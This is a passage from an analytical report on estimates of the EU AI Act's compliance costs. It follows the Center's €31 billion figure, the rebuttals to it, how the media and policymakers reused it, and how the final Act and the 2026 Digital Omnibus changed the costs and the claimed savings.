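Figures for actual spending are harder to find than estimates, partly because companies have had little time to spend anything. Under the timetable in the Irish government's *SME Test* (2025), the Act was to apply in phases until August 2027. Bonefeld-Dahl reports that compliance costs for DIGITALEUROPE's members have risen by 13 percent in six years, but that figure covers all regulation. Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer that wanted an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night,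 and dropped the project after assessing the Act's requirements. The article gives no cost for the project or for compliance.

One of Cobbaert's inputs now has a market price. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification body, charges €2,390 a day to assess a QMS under the AI Act, while Renda and colleagues assumed €1,550. Their estimate implies 21 to 42 days of auditing. If that number of days is still right, the audit would cost about €50,000 to €100,000 instead of €32,550 to €65,100, and the maximum for the first year would rise to roughly €437,000.

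The cost of the QMS is less certain. Renda and colleagues used ISO 9001, a general standard, as a stand-in because nobody had written one for AI. The standard designed for the AI Act came out in Britain only in July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), so every estimate described here predates it.

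## How the figures were used in the debate over the law

Mueller used his figures to argue that the EU had no need to hurry. He told Tech Monitor that he did not oppose all regulation, but that EU law already protected labour rights and banned discrimination and abuse of market power. If those laws failed to deal with AI, legislators could respond once they had evidence. He also thought the Act would slow a technology that Europe was already late to adopt. In the press release, Mueller noted that about 7 percent of non-financial businesses in Europe used AI, while the Commission wanted 75 percent of all businesses to use it by 2030. As an alternative, he proposed "algorithmic accountability", under which the operators of AI systems are responsible for the results.

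The Commission's spokesperson replied that Mueller had ignored the law's benefits. The spokesperson said that legal certainty and public trust would encourage people to use AI, and that a reputation for trustworthy products would help European companies invest and export. Mueller answered that there was no evidence that a "trust gap" existed or that it explained the weakness of European AI start-ups.

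Neither side gave evidence for its claim about trust. More companies use AI now, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites a Eurostat figure of 13.5 percent for companies with ten or more employees. This doesn't settle the argument, because companies adopted AI before the duties for high-risk AI systems started, and so without the law's full cost or any trust it might create.

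One weakness of relying on existing law is that, according to the Commission's web page on the AI Act, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may have no way to show discrimination. Algorithmic accountability would face the same problem unless operators had to test their systems and keep records. Renda and colleagues had estimated the cost of both tasks, so Mueller's alternative would also have had a compliance cost.

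Mueller's €31 billion estimate also leaves out the Act's benefits. He said it excluded further losses too, such as lower productivity growth and entrepreneurs leaving Europe. Spread over about 450 million people, the estimate comes to €14 per person per year. The support study's €4.4 billion, which assumes that 10 percent of systems are high-risk, comes to €2. Someone who thinks that protection from unfair hiring or credit decisions is worth more than €14 a year could accept Mueller's total and still support the Act. Commission staff expected the Act to reduce discrimination, deaths and injuries, but their 2025 summary of these effects does not give them a monetary value either.

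### Headlines and critics

The press reported the total immediately. An article excerpted on ITIF's site, *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), gave it in dollars and credited the Center. Mueller had used "chilling" to describe the law's effect on investment, but the trade site PYMNTS applied the word to the compliance cost in its headline, *EU’s AI Law Will Have ‘Chilling’ $36B Impact, Study Says*. The Commission's rebuttal appeared within two days, but CEPS published its correction only in late September, after what it called "numerous headlines".

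A writer for The Next Web attacked the Center on 27 July 2021 for its ties to industry. The article listed eight members of ITIF's board, seven of whom handled government affairs or public policy for technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The writer dismissed the report as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" without identifying a mistake in it, and called the Act's requirements basic protections for citizens.

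The list is a good reason to check Mueller's numbers, since these companies sell AI in Europe, but it doesn't show who paid for the report. Mueller also argued that the law's entry barriers favour established companies over new ones. This complicates the accusation because, if he is right, the companies on ITIF's board would suffer less than their smaller competitors.

The critics on record in 2021 were mostly officials and researchers: the Commission, CEPS, and Haataja and Bryson. Mueller later described the Center's opponents as "activists", but in the Center's December 2021 report, he and Barczentewicz had attributed the protests to the Commission and "a number of academics", and had cited Tech Monitor's article and Haataja and Bryson's paper.

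### The Center's replies

Barczentewicz and Mueller replied mainly by moving the argument from the high-risk share to the definition of AI. Under the draft Act, software counted as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex and it generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that the second condition excluded almost nothing, and that the list was so broad that a basic linear regression would qualify.

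Besides the school's spreadsheet macro, they described a recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a required licence, a chatbot that directs citizens to public services, and a city's road-pricing system. The recruitment website is a good example because the draft law listed recruitment as a high-risk use. The chatbot is a weaker example because it helps people find a service without deciding who can receive it.

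They proposed two narrower definitions. The first would cover only machine learning whose outputs people cannot understand or trace. They admitted that this would penalise systems that are accurate but hard to explain. This definition would also exempt a simple credit-scoring formula that discriminates, so long as people can follow it. The second would define AI by what a system can do, such as make decisions on its own that affect users' physical welfare. That would leave out most hiring software, although they wrote a few lines later that the law should apply to systems that judge job applications.

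Barczentewicz and Mueller also argued that the largest cost would come from companies and tools that never get built, and that this would "vastly outweigh" the costs in the support study. That is possible, but they did not estimate this cost. They repeated the Center's total as "upwards of €30B".

The following year, in the commentary *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*, Mueller accused the critics of "ad hominem attacks" and of denying that complex laws raise costs. The first charge fits The Next Web fairly well, but the second does not fit CEPS, which had called the costs of a quality management system "relevant", especially for SMEs, and accepted that reasonable people could put the cost of the Act higher or lower. Mueller did not answer CEPS's objection that most AI systems would not have to comply.

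Mueller's new evidence was a study by three Oxford economists, which found that the GDPR had reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8.1 percent on average. Small IT companies lost 12.5 percent and large ones 4.6 percent. The Commission had predicted that the GDPR would save businesses €2.3 billion a year, so Mueller had good reason to distrust its forecasts and to worry about small companies in particular. The comparison is much less useful for judging the €31 billion estimate, because the GDPR covers almost any company that holds personal data, whereas the AI Act imposes few duties on most AI systems.

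### Repetition without the conditions

In 2022 the World Economic Forum's website published *How businesses should respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article by Gragousian, an employee of the AI company DataRobot. Citing the Center, Gragousian wrote that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and that a business with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40 percent of its profits. The article did not limit either claim to high-risk systems. Gragousian still advised companies to invest in AI, and the site noted that the views were the author's alone.

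The figures changed more in the journal of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. In *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, Gassauer and Burch (2023) applied the 17 percent to all AI investment and wrote that high-risk systems would bring additional costs, although in the support study the 17 percent is the cost of the requirements for high-risk systems. Gassauer and Burch put the total for 2025 at €11.9 billion, compared with €11.4 billion in the study.

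They then took a company with a turnover of €10 million, a profit margin of 10 percent and compliance costs of €400,000, and said it would have "negative profits", although it would still make €600,000. In their conclusion, they put the cost of the whole Act at €1.6 to €3.3 billion, without explaining why this is so much lower than €11.9 billion. They attributed the €400,000 to the EU's impact assessment and did not mention the Center, so a reader would take it for an official figure.

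### Axel Voss's request

Voss's request for a review had more potential to affect the law. He asked the political groups' coordinators on the two committees responsible for the Act to order a "substitute impact assessment" from Parliament's own staff. He wanted it to focus on the share of AI systems that would be high-risk and on the cost of compliance.

Voss wrote that up to 35 percent of the European economy could be affected. He did not name the Center, but he almost certainly took the figure from it. His sentence begins "Tallying up the gross value added of the sectors covered by", the same words Tech Monitor had already used to report Mueller's reply to the Commission. Voss asked whether the Commission had a sound method for its 10 percent figure, and whether legislators should shorten the list of high-risk areas if the true share was larger.

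On the second, Voss wrote that setting up a quality management system costs "at least €400,000". Mueller had written "up to" that amount, and less than half of his figure was for the set-up. Voss also described a turnover of €10 million as the average for a European SME, which Mueller had not claimed in his press release. The real average must be far lower, because 94 percent of the EU's SMEs are microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees.

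The rest of the request is stronger and doesn't depend on the Center. Voss objected to the €32 hourly wage and asked why the Commission had left out legal advice and the loss from SMEs that decide not to invest in AI. These were real gaps in the official figures. He added that the Commission had made a similar mistake with the GDPR by counting the savings from uniform rules but not the cost of compliance. It is unclear whether the committees ever ordered the new assessment.

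### What changed in the final Act

The law that the EU adopted in 2024 is narrower than the draft on the disputed points. Readers can check its wording in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final Act has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The school's spreadsheet macro is therefore probably not AI under the final Act.

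The final Act exempts systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human decision. The exemptions do not cover systems that profile people, which rules out much of the software for hiring and credit scoring. European Commission staff assumed in 2025 that at most 20 percent of high-risk systems could qualify. If 20 percent did, a high-risk share of 10 percent would fall to 8 percent, and Mueller's 35 percent would fall to 28 percent.

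The draft mainly offered small companies lower assessment fees and priority access to supervised test environments. The final Act adds simpler technical documentation for SMEs and a simplified quality management system for microenterprises. Building a quality management system was the largest item in the €400,000 estimate, but most companies with 50 or 100 employees did not qualify for the simplified version.

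Other changes raised the cost. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, required companies to train their staff in AI and added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The 2021 estimates include neither change.

The narrower definition is weak evidence that the Center influenced the law. According to Gassauer and Burch, the support study, published three months before Mueller's report, had already recorded practitioners' complaints that the definition was too broad.

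People closer to the law have since supported the Center's policy case. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting inside the Commission, told a Swiss newspaper in 2025 that it would have been better "to close specific legal gaps". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him and also cites a call by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, to suspend the high-risk rules until their drawbacks are better understood. Mazzini's position is close to Mueller's in 2021, but neither Mazzini nor Draghi relies on Mueller's figures in the quoted remarks.

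### The postponement and its claimed savings

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems with a listed use and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The European Parliament research note *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Mueller's five-year period therefore ended before companies had to comply with any of the duties behind his €31 billion estimate, although some had begun to prepare.

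The Commission claimed that its proposal would save €297.2 to €433.2 million a year. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to train staff. The Commission's staff reached that figure by assuming a saving of €1,000, a rough guess, for each of the 222,750 companies with ten or more employees that use AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead kept a weaker duty. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so they will probably save less than the Commission claimed.

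Postponing the high-risk rules accounted for another €68 to €204 million in savings. The staff started from the 2021 impact assessment, which put compliance and verification at €200 to €600 million a year, and assumed that costs would be 34 percent higher without technical standards. The 34 percent comes from a survey with 44 responses. Taking the midpoint of each answer range (and 80 percent for "over 80") reproduces it, but only if the 40 percent of respondents who gave no estimate are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give 57 percent, and a saving of €113 to €340 million. The saving should end once the standards exist, although the Commission listed it as recurring.

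The press also reported these figures without their conditions. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies. In the Commission's table, only €2.5 million comes from that relief, and nearly all the rest comes from the training duty. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticised the projected savings from the Commission's wider digital package as "overly simplistic" and one-sided.

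The amendments mostly give companies with high-risk systems more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". That seems too harsh in the case of machinery makers, who no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that this saves a typical SME up to €600,000 in the first year, using the questionable sum from Bonefeld-Dahl's article. Medical devices did not get the same treatment, so the industry that supplied the €400,000 estimate still faces both sets of rules.

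The Commission's staff acknowledged in 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, which may help to explain why the 2021 figures are still in use. In March 2026, the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article in The Parliament Magazine used the €31 billion figure without a source, and the text below never mentioned it. The text puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion. It also repeats the claims about 40 percent of profits and 20 percent less AI investment, without naming the Center. The €31 billion, 40 percent and 20 percent figures all match Mueller's press release, so the headline figure very likely comes from there. The €3.3 billion may also date from 2021, as it equals the top of the range that Gassauer and Burch attribute to the support study.
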